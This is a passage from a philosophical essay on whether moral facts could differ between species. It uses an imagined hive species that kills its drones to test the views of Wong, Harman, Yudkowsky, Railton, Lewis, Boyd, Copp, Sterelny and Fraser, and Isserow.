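Wong's book develops the view he shares with Flanagan and Sarkissian, that human nature limits which moralities can be true but does not narrow them to one. For example, self-interest runs too deep in human beings for anyone to count on pure altruism, so every adequate morality must include some rule of returning good for good. Children need close and lasting care to become capable adults, so an adequate morality must also support something like the family. Many moralities meet these conditions, and they differ mainly in which of their shared values they put first. Within these limits, Wong holds, a group's accepted norms determine what is morally true for its members.

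Wong argues for this partly from a familiar experience. Someone who disagrees with a friend about how much a grown child owes to her parents may see that the friend is reasonable, and may become less sure that there is only one right answer. Wong calls this moral ambivalence, and thinks the existence of several true moralities explains it best. The reviewer doubts that the feeling is common enough to support that conclusion. Most people can call an opponent reasonable and still think the opponent is wrong. Wong also argues that the facts about human beings exclude some moralities but allow more than one, and the reviewer finds this argument stronger.

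But accepting that argument brings back the problem with cultures. The reviewer imagines a few Confucian families living in the United States, where most people put individual choice ahead of duty to parents. If the larger society's norms determine what is morally true, these families are mistaken merely because they are outnumbered. If belonging to the Confucian tradition gives them their own morality, it is unclear what is true for someone who belongs to both groups, as most of their children will. If each person's mix of loyalties counts, there may be nearly as many moralities as people, which Wong wants to avoid.

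A species-relative realist can accept Wong's limits and add no others. Practices that human nature excludes, such as leaving infants without care, would then be wrong for all human beings whatever their customs, and anything within the limits would be permissible. Most people hope a moral theory will settle more than this, since many of their hardest disagreements are between options within the limits.

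### The agent's facts or the judge's

Suppose moral facts differ between human beings and the hive species. A hive worker kills her brother in the autumn, and a human visitor who sees it says she has done wrong. Whether the visitor is right depends on whose moral facts apply, and relativists have given two kinds of answer, which Harman distinguishes in *What Is Moral Relativism?* One is that different agents can be subject to different ultimate moral demands. The other is that a moral judgment refers implicitly to some person, group or standard, which may be the speaker's own. If the demands on the agent decide the matter, the worker's act comes under hive morality, whoever is judging it. If the speaker's standard decides it, the visitor is applying human morality.

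In the table, hive morality requires the killing, and human morality forbids anyone to kill a healthy brother to save food.

| Who calls the killing wrong | The agent's species decides | The judge's species decides |
|---|---|---|
| A human visitor | False | True |
| Another member of the hive species | False | False |

The agent reading fits more naturally with realism because it gives one answer about the act, and a human can get that answer wrong by not knowing enough about the hive. It is also what people usually mean when they say that another species would have its own moral facts. It is much harder to accept when the victim is human. Members of the hive species start out indifferent to other species. If a colony destroyed a village to plant clover, hive morality might permit this, and the villagers would then be mistaken in calling it wrong.

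The villagers are right on the judge reading, but so is a member of the colony who says there was nothing wrong with it, so the villagers have gained less than they might think. Human morality might also be more tolerant than is assumed in the table. It could include a principle that creatures should live according to their own natures where nobody minds. Since the drone does not mind dying, the visitor might have no complaint even by human standards.

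### Harman's beings from outer space

A case of this kind is central to Gilbert Harman's famous defence of relativism, first published in 1975. The Spanish edition, *Una defensa del relativismo moral* (Harman, 2015), describes intelligent beings from outer space who land on Earth and care nothing for human life or happiness. The fact that an action would injure one of us gives them no reason to avoid it. Harman thinks it would be odd to say that these beings ought not to hurt us, or that it would be wrong of them to attack. We would still resist, and we could call them terrible enemies and try to destroy them.

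The argument depends on what Harman calls inner judgments, such as the judgment that someone ought to have done something, or that it was wrong of them to do what they did. A speaker who makes an inner judgment endorses certain reasons to act and implies that the agent has them. Harman assumes that a person's reasons come from their goals, desires or intentions. If the beings have no desire or goal that our safety would serve, they have no reason to spare us, and the inner judgment that they ought to spare us falsely implies that they do.

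Harman expresses this by treating the moral "ought" as a relation between four things:

Ought(A, D, C, M).

Here A is an agent, D a type of action, C the considerations that bear on it and M a set of motivating attitudes. The formula means roughly that, given C and the fact that A has M, the best reasons support A's doing D. In an ordinary inner judgment, the speaker, the audience and the agent all share M, which Harman hypothesizes consists of intentions to keep to an implicit agreement. A speaker can also refer to attitudes they don't share, as in "As a Christian, you ought to turn the other cheek; I propose to hit back." A human visitor could likewise tell a worker that, as a member of the hive, she ought to kill her brother, without endorsing the killing.

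Harman's restriction applies only to inner judgments. He thinks we can still say that it ought not to be the case that such beings kill people, meaning that it is a terrible thing, but that we cannot properly describe them as failing to act as they should.

Harman says the same about some human beings, which is a problem for a species-relative view. His examples include Hitler and a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, who was brought up to respect only the "family" and is about to kill a bank manager. Harman finds it odd to say that it was wrong *of Hitler* to order the extermination of the Jews, though what Hitler did was certainly wrong and Hitler was evil. He thinks the judgment sounds too weak because the moral considerations behind it could not have moved Hitler, not because the crime was so great. By contrast, if someone thought that Stalin went ahead with mass murder reluctantly,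 to prevent something worse, it would not sound odd for that person to add that Stalin ought not to have done it. For Harman, these judgments depend on what moves the agent, and the agent's species is relevant only so far as it affects that. Someone who wants human morality to bind the hired killer but not the alien needs a different argument, perhaps Wong's.

The main objection is that the beings might have a moral reason to spare us even though they don't care about it. Harman encountered this objection in his own classes. Harman's *Relativism, Truth, and Testing*, in which the invaders have become Martians, describes how students respond when told that the Martians have no reason whatsoever to refrain from harming people. Some agree at once that it would not be wrong of the Martians to harm people. Others first say that it would be wrong, then change their minds when reminded that the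 Martians have no reason to refrain. A third kind of student takes "no reason" to mean no reason of self-interest, and cannot see how the Martians could lack a *moral* reason. Harman concludes that such a student is not a relativist. But the student has also identified the assumption on which the argument most depends, that human suffering gives the Martians a reason only if they care about it. The student thinks it is a reason for them either way, as thin ice is for a skater who hasn't noticed it. In 1975 Harman assumed, against Kant, that reason alone gives nobody a motive to refrain from harming others, and left the full discussion for another occasion.

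One can also accept Harman's view of reasons but reject his conclusion. Railton thinks a moral requirement can apply to someone who has no reason to obey it. If he is right, it could be wrong of the beings to kill us even if nothing we could say would give them a reason to stop. Telling them so would be useless, which may be why it sounds odd, but it could still be true.

### Yudkowsky's fixed standard

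The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky would say that the beings ought not to hurt us. In essays published in 2008, he proposed that "should" names one particular standard, the one that human values pick out. This standard can differ from what people currently approve of, because people can reason badly or lack information, and their values include ways of correcting themselves. On this view, aliens with other values are guided by something other than morality, rather than by a different morality.

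Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with an imaginary species that cares about sorting pebbles into heaps and approves of a heap only if it contains a prime number of pebbles. These creatures argue and even fight about large heaps, and some of them are right about which heaps are correct. Humans can agree with them about which numbers are prime, but we don't think primality has anything to do with what anyone should do. Similarly, a human and a hive worker could agree that hive values favour killing drones, and Yudkowsky would still hold that the worker should not kill them if human values on reflection condemn it.

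The standard would not change if human beings changed. Suppose a decorator names a shade of paint after the colour of her neighbour's front door. If the neighbour repaints the door, the name still refers to the old shade. In the same way, if everyone took a drug that made them enjoy murder, murder would remain wrong in the sense that the word has now. Yudkowsky can therefore agree with critics who say that torture would be wrong even if we had evolved to like it, because our word "wrong" would still apply to torture in that imagined history. A theory on which moral facts follow the nature of the species, whatever it becomes, has more difficulty answering them.

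Yudkowsky's view resembles the judge reading when a human speaks, since the visitor's claim that the killing is wrong is true on both. The two views differ when a member of the hive speaks. On the judge reading, she makes a moral claim that is true relative to her own species. Yudkowsky holds that her word is about something else and that "right" is a bad translation of it.

One objection is that a hive philosopher could likewise say that her word names a fixed standard, that humans are guided by something else, and that they fail by her standard whenever they let a drone live. Each side would be correct in its own language. Yudkowsky accepts that no argument has to persuade every possible mind, but denies that this makes morality arbitrary, since "arbitrary" is itself a criticism we make by our own standards. This is consistent, but it gives the human standard a special position only in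 human vocabulary, so it shows only that our values are better than the hive's by our own standards.

Yudkowsky also needs human values to agree closely enough to pick out one standard. David Lewis's theory of value raises the same question of who "we" are. If people's values would converge after careful reflection, everyone can mean the same thing by "should". If not, a Confucian father and his individualist daughter who argue about whom she should marry may be referring to different standards. Yudkowsky would then have to treat the daughter as he treats the hive worker, as someone who is not talking about what her father calls right.

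## Moral value as what fully informed members of a species would want

Railton explains what is good for someone by asking what that person would want if they knew everything relevant and reasoned well. Because he considers one person at a time, he doesn't first have to show that human values agree. He then explains right and wrong in terms of what is good for everyone an act affects. A creature's motivational psychology matters at both stages, though in different ways.

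### What is good for Lonnie

People often want things that would do them no good. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, mentions a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. If her good were whatever she wants now, marrying him would be good for her.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. He is homesick, but he is also dehydrated and doesn't know it. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse. Railton imagines a second version of him, Lonnie-Plus, who has unlimited powers of thought and imagination and knows everything about Lonnie's body, mind, history and circumstances. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to drink clear liquids, so drinking them is good for Lonnie.

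The standard is what Lonnie-Plus would want himself to seek if he were in Lonnie's position, which can differ from what he wants in his own. For example, Lonnie-Plus has no use for more information because he already has all of it, but he may well want Lonnie to learn more.

Railton calls Lonnie's present wants his *subjective interests*. His *objective interests* are the facts about him and his situation that would lead Lonnie-Plus to give the advice he does. Something is good for a person if and only if it would satisfy one of that person's objective interests. This goodness is "non-moral" because it does not yet imply anything about what Lonnie owes to anyone else.

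The relevant facts include facts about Lonnie's motivational psychology, such as his tastes, how much he would dislike the clear liquids and whether he could learn to like them. Railton says that he is describing human value, which exists only because humans do. He doesn't assume that all humans have the same interests, only that people will have similar interests so far as they and their situations are similar. Hull's doubts about human nature therefore do little to weaken the account at this stage, because it does not need any trait that every human shares.

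Railton also accepts that some people may be made in such a way that they need quite unpleasant things to flourish. He would rather call such things cruel or ugly than deny that they could be good for someone. The death of a hive worker's brother might be good for her in this way.

Railton thinks these interests are real partly because they help to explain what happens to people. In his example, another traveller, Tad, is in the same condition as Lonnie but wants clear liquids and drinks them. Tad recovers while Lonnie stays listless, because Tad's wants match his interests better. Lonnie can also learn to want clear liquids without understanding why they help. He happens to buy some 7-Up, feels better, and after several such trips comes to want clear drinks whenever he is ill abroad.

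### From each person's good to what is right

Railton observes that moral judgments typically concern the interests of more than one person, and that the strongest person's interests do not automatically win. He proposes that an act is right if it would be rational to approve of it given full and vivid information and equal weight for the interests of everyone it might affect. Sinclair (2006), in *Two Kinds of Naturalism in Ethics*, restates rightness as an act's disposition to win the approval of ideally rational people who consider the matter in this way.

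"Rational" here means good at choosing means to ends. The approvers add no ends of their own, so their species should not matter. Psychology affects what is right only through the interests they count.

Railton describes his theory as consequentialist, aggregative and maximising: it judges acts by their results, adds up the effects on different individuals and favours the best total. It differs from classical utilitarianism because he does not assume that happiness is the only good. In simplified form, the right act is the one with the highest value of

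S(a) = v₁(a) + v₂(a) + … + vₙ(a),

where vᵢ(a) is how far act *a* serves the objective interests of individual *i*.

Suppose five human siblings have too little food for the winter. If they share it, they will all go hungry, and there is a one in ten chance that they will all die. If they kill one brother quickly, the other four will eat well and survive. A hive colony of one drone and four workers faces the same choice.

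The first step is to work out what each of them would want if fully informed. The human brother would want very much to live, and the others would grieve for him and fear being next. We assume that the drone would still hardly mind dying, and that he and the workers would all dread the end of the colony as much as a human dreads death. The table gives invented numbers for these losses. A human death counts as 100, as does the end of the colony for each member of the hive.

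| Loss | Human siblings | Hive colony |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger, if they share | 5 × 5 = 25 | 5 × 5 = 25 |
| One in ten risk that all die, if they share | 5 × 10 = 50 | 5 × 10 = 50 |
| **Total from sharing** | **75** | **75** |
| Loss to the brother they kill | 100 | 1 |
| Loss to the other four | 4 × 20 = 80 | 0 |
| **Total from killing** | **180** | **1** |

The second step is to add up the losses. Sharing is right for the siblings and killing is right for the colony, although the rule and the circumstances are the same. Each total covers only one species, so the example avoids the harder problem of weighing human interests against hive interests.

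The result for the hive depends on the assumption that a fully informed drone would still not mind dying. If he could vividly imagine the summers ahead of him, he might want them. If he then counted his death as a loss of 80, killing him would be wrong even if every member of the colony approved. Sidgwick suspected that a superior bee would look for a milder solution. On this view, whether he was right depends on what drones would want if they knew more.

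It would be hard to tell by watching the colony whether the killing is in the drones' interest. Railton expects a society that discounts a group's interests to be prone to unrest, which may in time push its norms towards giving those interests more weight. But he says unrest may not appear if the group is weak or scattered, fears repression, or has been brought up not to want what would be good for it. He notes that plantation slavery in the New World lasted for hundreds of years. The drones' failure to resist is therefore weak evidence that the killing is in their interest. The few drones that workers have spared would provide better evidence.

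Sinclair doubts that rightness explains events such as revolts. If rightness is a disposition to win approval under highly idealised conditions, then conditions that never occur would have to help cause a real revolt, which is implausible. If rightness is instead whatever underlies that disposition, Railton has not shown that it explains anything independently, since the hunger of the people whom the rulers ignored might explain the revolt just as well. Sinclair suggests that Railton could keep his account by no longer requiring rightness to explain such events. Railton would then lose one of his main reasons for thinking that the account describes something real.

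Even if the theory succeeds, it is only partly species-relative, because it applies one rule to every species, as utilitarianism does. Railton describes his moral point of view as "impartial yet human" and says that moral thinking has come to reject any limit narrower than the species. These remarks leave it unclear whether the interests of other rational species would count, though his phrase "all potentially affected individuals" suggests that they would.

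Someone who wants morality to vary more deeply across species will ask why the hive should count its members equally. Railton bases impartiality on how human beings use moral judgments. Members of the hive might care about the colony as a whole and see no point in adding up what is good for each of them. If their nature determines both the rule they should follow and the interests it takes into account, Railton's second step needs replacing.

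### Lewis's "we"

David Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, defines a value as something, of the appropriate category, that we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. This definition does not start from impartiality. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, explains what Lewis means by valuing and by ideal conditions. To value something is to desire to desire it, so a smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes he didn't want one does not value smoking. Conditions are ideal when we can imagine the thing fully. Someone wondering about the value of a solitary life would have to imagine what years of it would be like.

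Lewis calls his theory subjective because it reduces facts about value to facts about our psychology, but we can still be wrong about what is valuable. For example, a man may sincerely value solitude and be mistaken, because he would stop valuing it if he could imagine it properly.

The definition depends on who "we" are. According to Nolan, who counts as "we" may depend on how widely people share the relevant dispositions, and in the extreme case someone who talks about value speaks only for himself. Members of the hive species dislike pain as much as humans do, so a human who says that freedom from pain is a value might be speaking for both species, while one who says the same of a long life is probably speaking only for humans. If so, the definition need not specify in advance that value is relative to species. Value will be relative to species where dispositions divide along species lines,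 and elsewhere it may be relative to a larger or smaller group.

Lewis also considers what would follow if our dispositions had been different. He denies that his theory implies different things would then have been values, but admits that "it comes too close for comfort". A defender could tie the definition to the dispositions we actually have, much as Yudkowsky ties the word "should" to the values we have now. This deals with imagined changes in ourselves, but helps less with a second species that really exists and has different dispositions.

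Lewis would have rejected Railton's equal counting even for human beings. He called an ethics that extends too universally "a betrayal of our particular affections", and thought loyalty and honour central to morality. Nolan, relying partly on two letters Lewis wrote in 1991, takes Lewis to hold that different people properly pursue different values, as when each person tries to be a good friend to their own friends. On such a view, a worker could start from loyalty to her own colony, which would leave open whether the interests of a drone or of a neighbouring colony mattered to her at all.

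This makes Lewis's theory a better model than Railton's for thoroughly species-relative values, but it is a less complete account of morality. As Nolan points out, Lewis explained what values are but did not say where duties come from or how to balance them against values. Even if the colony's survival is a value for the hive, it doesn't follow that a worker has a duty to kill for it.

### Advice from a stranger

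Lonnie-Plus needs only a little medical knowledge to help Lonnie, but full-information theories demand much more. According to Norlin's (1995) review of an article by the philosopher Connie Rosati, such theories require the adviser to grasp, in imagination as well as intellect, a person's situation and the various ways her life might go.

Don Loeb objects that a fully informed adviser would be very unlike the person they were advising. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of this objection, the adviser might be suicidally depressed, or terrified by knowing every danger in the world. It is hard to see why such a person's wishes should determine what is good for a tourist with an upset stomach.

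Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the whole approach is unworkable. One difficulty, which Rosati also raises, is that what we know affects what our experiences are like. An adviser who knows everything cannot know first-hand what it is like to live in ignorance. For instance, someone who knows how every detective story ends can no longer experience reading one for the first time. They might remember doing so before they knew the endings, but everything they have since learned colours that memory and may make it a poor guide to what the experience was like.

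Rosati adds that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about, and doubts that a fully informed self has the authority to say what that good is. *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (Beaulieu 1997) takes her to object that the theory identifies people with their present motives, although their ideals may conflict with those motives. A timid man who admires courage might receive advice suited to a timid life. Beaulieu replies that we can treat his ideals as part of his motivation. That seems right for an ideal he already holds, but it doesn't help with one he would adopt only after becoming a different sort of person.

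Railton anticipated part of this. He grants that Lonnie-Plus may be unable to set aside his own wishes when considering what to want for Lonnie. He treats this as a measurement problem, since giving someone perfect information may disturb what we are trying to find out. Even asking people what they prefer can change their preferences.

His main reply is that the interest explains the advice, and not the other way round. He compares this to radioactive decay. If the chance of a sample of uranium decaying at a certain rate is one in five, a perfectly informed physicist would expect that rate with a confidence of one in five, because that is the chance. Likewise, facts about Lonnie's body and mind make clear liquids good for him. If omniscience drove Lonnie-Plus mad, his advice would no longer reliably reflect those facts, but the facts would be the same.

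This largely answers Loeb, but it creates another difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks what makes the liquids good for Lonnie if the advice does not. Physicists can say a good deal about chances without mentioning ideal physicists, but Railton identifies objective interests through what the adviser would want. Thornton, in *Facts, Values, and Norms*, a review of Railton's collected essays, similarly complains that Railton avoids the hardest question, how a world of facts can contain anything correct or incorrect. One could say that some things are simply good and that a well-informed person would want them for that reason. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, attributes this kind of view to the philosopher James Griffin, who thinks it reasonable to desire only what is good. But then psychology would no longer settle what is good, and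 there would be less reason to expect what is good to differ between species.

The difficulty is greater with two species. Dehydration explains why Lonnie should drink, and something quite different explains why the colony's survival is good for a worker. The obvious common feature is that fully informed individuals would want these goods, but Railton says this is not what makes them good. He could compare these goods to health. Aliens with bodies nothing like ours could still be healthy, because health has similar effects in both species, such as energy and long life. Serving a creature's interests might likewise tend to leave it satisfied, whatever it is made of. This explanation fits Lonnie better than the drone, because the drone will not be alive to feel satisfied when the colony survives the winter.

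### Idealising a mind unlike one's own

What is good for a hive worker depends on what *she* would want if fully informed. A human who tries to work this out may only imagine how a human would feel in her place. A worker could just as easily make the same mistake about humans, by assuming that none of them would fear death once they understood it.

Railton gives two reasons to think there are definite facts about what an idealised person would want. First, we can often tell how a small change in belief would affect someone's desires, and a large change might be made up of many small ones. He admits that this works only if the order of the changes makes no difference, which he calls a big "if". Second, as people's beliefs become more alike, their desires tend to as well, so a complete set of beliefs might largely fix a person's desires.

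The evidence for the second reason comes from human beings, who share much of their motivational psychology with one another. A human and a hive worker could agree on every fact and still want different things, so we cannot use patterns in human desires to predict how information would change hers. Patterns within the hive species might be just as regular, but we would have to study that species to find them.

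Small changes in belief are a more promising guide, since humans could tell the workers new facts one at a time and see which wants remained. They could also ask the workers about their interests, since Railton expects individuals to judge their own interests better than outsiders do, other things being equal. So far, the hive's strangeness only makes the evidence harder for humans to collect. Hive psychologists studying their own kind would have no more trouble than human psychologists have studying humans.

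A deeper problem arises if full information includes knowing what it is like to be a member of another species. A worker who learned this by feeling a human's fear of death might come to fear her own death. Her informed self would then be partly human, and its wishes would be doubtful evidence of what is good for a worker. But if she could not feel that fear, she would not be fully informed. Railton can partly avoid this problem because he requires full information about the individual's own constitution and circumstances. A worker whose colony has never met a human may not need to know how humans feel. But his second step requires vivid knowledge of everyone an act might affect. To judge an act that affects both a colony and a village, someone would have to know what it is like to have each kind of mind, without letting either distort their view of the other.

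## Moral rules as what makes cooperation last in a species

Some naturalist moral realists ask what creatures need from one another and which practices provide it. They think moral facts are more like whether a hive survived the winter than like what one of its workers would want if she were fully informed, which is much harder to find out. Most of the evidence comes from history and the social sciences, so nobody has to imagine having two kinds of mind at once.

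### Boyd's cluster of human goods

Boyd (1988), in *How to Be a Moral Realist*, starts from the goods people need most. Besides bodily needs such as food and health, he thinks the list probably includes love and friendship, working with others, control over one's own life, art and intellectual life, and physical recreation. Which needs belong on the list is an empirical question, which he expects to be difficult.

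In moderation, these goods tend to support each other. A woman who controls her own working hours can see her friends, and her friends help her when she is ill. Boyd thinks certain attitudes and institutions also hold the goods together, such as mutual respect, democracy, social equality, rules of courtesy and access to education. He calls this *homeostasis*, the word physiologists use for how a body keeps its temperature steady. Moral goodness consists in the cluster of goods together with the mechanisms that unify it. An action, policy or character trait is good to the extent that it helps people obtain these goods or strengthens the mechanisms.

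Boyd compares goodness to health. A healthy person has many traits that tend to occur together because each helps to maintain the others, but no short definition captures them all. When a patient has some of these traits and lacks others, there may be no fact about whether she is healthier than another patient. Boyd accepts that some moral questions likewise have no answer, though he thinks this happens far more often in philosophers' invented cases than in ordinary life.

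He also thinks that people learn about the good from social experiments, most of them unplanned. For instance, nobody could know how much democracy would help to hold human goods together until the first limited democracies existed. He says people could see how deeply peculiar slavery was only once they had that experience.

Members of the hive species would have a different cluster. They need food and freedom from pain as we do, but they may have little need to control their own lives, and they would rank the colony's survival near the top. The mechanisms would differ too, and might include killing the drones each autumn, since this protects the winter stores on which everything else depends.

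Boyd defines moral goodness by *human* needs and does not extend his account to other species in this way. He says that nonhuman minds might understand the facts about moral goodness and be entirely indifferent to them. Taken literally, this puts him close to Yudkowsky, because the hive would have its own goods but "morally good" would refer only to ours. Which reading is right depends partly on his theory of reference. On that theory, as Brogaard and Slote explain in *Against and For Ethical Naturalism* (2022), a moral word refers to the property that causally regulates our use of it. On either reading, the two species have different needs, and different practices satisfy them.

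### Copp's code for a society

Boyd treats obligation and justice as derived from goodness but does not give the derivation. David Copp begins with rules instead. In *Morality, Normativity, and Society* (1995), he argues that any society needs a shared moral code for its members to live together successfully.

Copp, in *Is Society-Centered Moral Theory a Contemporary Version of Natural Law Theory?*, says that the point of morality is to let people in a society get along, cope with shared difficulties and cooperate so that they can meet their needs and flourish. Some moral codes would do this better than others. On his view, a code is justified for a society if and only if the society would be rational to choose it as its moral code over any other. Moral truths follow from the justified code, so if that code prohibits theft, it is true that theft is wrong.

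A society's actual moral code may differ from the justified one. Suppose everyone in a fishing village thinks it is morally permissible to catch as many fish as they like, and the stock is about to collapse. The village would be rational to choose a code that limits the catch, so overfishing is wrong there even though nobody thinks so. The moral facts depend on what the village needs and on how well different codes would meet those needs.

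The philosopher David Braybrooke finds a similar idea in the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas. Braybrooke holds that human beings will thrive only under certain rules, and that they are generally inclined to follow them. In discussing Braybrooke, Copp imagines a world where our rules don't meet these conditions. Braybrooke thinks its inhabitants would have to be very unlike actual human beings, and Copp infers that on such a theory different rules would presumably apply to them. A human rule against killing one's brothers fails both conditions in the hive, because it would endanger the colony every winter and the workers would be ashamed to follow it.

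Copp ties moral codes to societies, not to species. A species' nature matters because it affects what all its societies need. He finds it plausible that every human being has a duty not to torture, at least in most circumstances, and that societies' ability to thrive depends partly on torture being rare. But two human societies with different needs could have partly different codes, and a town of humans and hive workers might have a single code of its own.

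The answer also depends on what counts as a rational choice for a society. A colony that put its own survival first might sacrifice the drones even if they were terrified of dying, while one that needed a code acceptable to every member could sacrifice them only if they really didn't mind. We can't tell which way of choosing is right from facts about what the hive needs.

### Sterelny and Fraser's near-optimal norms

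Sterelny and Fraser (2017), in *Evolution and Moral Realism*, give a more specific account of what moral rules are for. People who cooperate usually produce more than they could separately, and this surplus is the profit of cooperation. But hunters who do most of the work and get the least meat will eventually stop taking part. On this account, moral truths are maxims that belong to "near-optimal normative packages". These are sets of norms that would help a group that adopted them to produce large profits from cooperation and share them fairly enough for the cooperation to last.

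Sterelny and Fraser don't expect one package of norms to be best for everyone. The best norms for a group depend on its size, its way of life and how varied its members are. There may also be a trade-off between increasing the profit from cooperation and distributing it well.

They also explain why moral feelings should be any guide to these facts, which a realist who answers Ruse has to do. They describe three ways in which people come to accept norms that help them cooperate:

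- Children notice how others react to what they do. A child who shares her food sees that her friend is pleased and feels pleased herself, which makes sharing easy to learn.
- People observe neighbours who live by other norms, and can see whether those neighbours help each other or spend their lives in feuds.
- Groups whose norms keep the peace tend to do better than others, so their norms spread.

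None of these is very reliable, and moral thinking also serves other purposes, such as showing which group a person belongs to. Sterelny and Fraser therefore claim only that moral thinking is partly successful. They compare it to ancient astronomy, which was wrong about what the planets were but good enough for navigation and calendars. Witch-hunting, by contrast, did not achieve even what the witch-hunters wanted, since burning people did not prevent crop failures.

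A different psychology would change which packages work. Sterelny and Fraser think that a rule against cruelty probably belongs to most good packages for human beings. But they conjecture that our response to cruelty would be different if a cooperative world were possible only with wide social support for cruel punishment. In a footnote, they add that a norm of taking pleasure in others' pain might belong to an optimal package if it helped to recruit people to punish bullies and freeloaders.

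Sterelny and Fraser's theory also implies that an intelligent species could lack morality. Rational animals might, for example, live alone, meet only to mate, and leave their eggs to hatch unattended. If they did not cooperate and could gain nothing by starting to, no norms would count as near-optimal for them. Copp's theory would hardly apply to them either, because they have no society. They would still have needs, so some things might count as goods for them under an extended version of Boyd's theory, but few social mechanisms would hold those goods together.

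### Whether human beings could have more than one morality

Boyd thinks his moral realism depends on optimism about human beings. He thinks it would most plausibly be false if human goods did not fit together well enough. There might be two or more stable ways of combining them, each able to sustain a morality but neglecting some goods to a degree we would find unacceptable. If fixed features of human nature caused this, no political or economic progress would cure it. Many hard moral disagreements would then occur because people were loyal to different moralities without realising it.

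Upbringing would widen the gap. Boyd says that people feel a need more strongly when they grow up in a community that honours it. Similarly, if a people who prize music teach their children to need it, silence is worse for those children than for others. Some of a community's moral beliefs would then be true partly because the community had adopted them.

Boyd considers this possible but pessimistic. He says it would refute moral realism "as that doctrine is ordinarily construed", but would not show that moral facts are social constructions. The community's beliefs would *cause* its members to have certain needs, but what satisfied those needs would not be a matter of opinion. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) cites this passage in reply to Sharon Street, to support the view that two communities could mean different things by "good" and both be stating truths that don't depend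 on anyone's mind.

Whether this counts as realism depends partly on how realism is defined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists relativism among the anti-realist views. Isserow points out that another naturalist, Frank Jackson, expects human moralities to converge but would accept relativism if they did not. She wonders whether the difference between realism and relativism can depend on such an empirical guess, and leaves the question open.

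Boyd's optimism about a single morality extends only to human beings. He is optimistic because he thinks human needs form a unified cluster, which gives no reason to expect human and hive needs to form a single cluster. If several human moralities could each rest on facts that are independent of opinion, the moralities of two species could too. The case for two species is simpler in one respect, because the hive's dispositions are inborn rather than a result of its moral teaching.

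### Why most people have reason to be moral

On each of these theories, moral facts are facts about needs or cooperation that a particular person might not care about. Many philosophers object that morality has more authority than this, because it gives every agent a normative reason to act, whatever that agent wants.

Naturalists raise this objection too. In *Morality in a Natural World*, Copp points out that the belief that honesty is good bears directly on what to do, while the belief that honesty is rare does not. He says that on theories like Boyd's and Railton's, goodness matters in this way only because people typically care about it. But people also typically like sweet things, so by the same test sweetness would be a normative property, which Copp thinks is implausible.

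Boyd answers that goodness concerns fundamental human needs, so it gives any psychologically normal person some reason to act. He adds that sympathy helps people recognise how others are faring and also makes them care about it. Someone who lacks sympathy will therefore usually be both a poor judge of what is good and indifferent to it.

Isserow tries to show that the connection between morality and reasons is strong, though not necessary. She compares "human beings have reason to be moral" with "elephants care for their young". Most elephants do, but the claim also means that this care is central to how elephants live. Calves mature slowly, need milk for years and are usually born one at a time. Mothers in zoos and circuses reject or kill their calves surprisingly often, partly because many had little contact with older females when young. These cases have a special explanation, so they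 don't make the generalisation false.

Isserow assumes, as many naturalists do, that a person's reasons depend on what that person cares about. She therefore looks for evidence that concern for morality is deeply rooted in human life.

Part of Isserow's evidence is about emotions. In the power-to-take game, one player can claim part of another's earnings, and the victim can respond by destroying some of those earnings, leaving less to take. She cites a study of this game by Ronald Bosman and Frans van Winden as evidence that the angrier people are, the more they will sacrifice to punish mistreatment. She also cites work by Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showing that infants prefer those who are helpful.

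Other evidence concerns dependence and reputation. People have needed one another's help throughout human history, and Michael Tomasello reports that children often turn practical tasks into cooperative games, so they seem to value doing things together for its own sake. People also want to be thought well of. When Andrew Vonasch and colleagues questioned people, many said they would prefer prison, amputation or even death to a badly damaged reputation. These answers are weak evidence of what people would do, but they suggest that people care a great deal about their reputations.

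Isserow thinks Hume's knave is too optimistic if he hopes to get the benefits of a good name while cheating in secret. People are fairly good at predicting whether others will cooperate, especially others they know, and emotions such as guilt are hard to fake. Being good is therefore the best way for most people to seem good.

The very rich and powerful are a harder case. Isserow thinks that even they depend on others to some extent, noting that share prices in Elon Musk's companies have fallen after his careless remarks. She admits that Louis XIV did not depend on investors in this way. If such people lack reasons to be moral, she would treat their position as too unusual to count against the generalisation. This is less convincing than her treatment of the zoo elephants, because powerful people have done much of the harm that moral rules are meant to prevent.

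Isserow hopes to show that people *often* have decisive reason to be moral, and *very often* have sufficient reason. Her evidence shows only that most people have motives that favour helping others and keeping a good name. She does not say how large the effects were in the studies she cites, so it is difficult to know how often these motives outweigh money, fear or convenience. A good name can also depend on doing what the neighbours approve of, which may be wrong. Isserow replies that the same emotions often lead people to resist bad customs, as they must if resistance is ever to succeed.

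### Outsiders, and a species of outsiders

Isserow accepts that morality does not give everyone a reason to follow it. She concedes that it gives none to an *outsider*, someone who lacks ordinary human motives, feels no guilt, does not care what others think and is content to live without them. Her closest real example is the extreme psychopath.

Isserow thinks we can still truly call the outsider a villain. We can't accuse them of ignoring reasons they have, but she doubts that we need to. She says it is bad to be a fool but arguably worse to be a jerk. She also denies that we must have something to say to an outsider. A moral conversation needs common ground, and where there is none, the outsider is "someone to be controlled or contained" rather than convinced. If we still feel that outsiders must have reasons, this is probably because we understand other people by assuming they are like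 us.

Isserow's answer concerns unusual human beings and doesn't transfer easily to a whole species. The psychopath is an exception among creatures who mostly care about morality, whereas a hive worker is an ordinary member of her species. "Hive workers have reason to follow hive morality" could be as robust a generalisation as the one about elephants. Hive workers and human beings may have no reason to follow each other's morality. Each species would then be outsiders to the other, and if outsiders are only to be contained, each would have the same case for containing the other.

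It is too early to give up on conversation, because the workers, unlike Isserow's outsider, can take part in moral life. They argue about right and wrong, feel shame and know what it is to have a duty. If a colony began to trade honey for tools with a village, each side would come to depend on the other and would have a reputation to protect. Dependence and reputation both give human beings reason to be moral, and they would then exist between the species even without sympathy. However, these reasons might disappear when the trade stopped, and a village with nothing to sell would never have had them.

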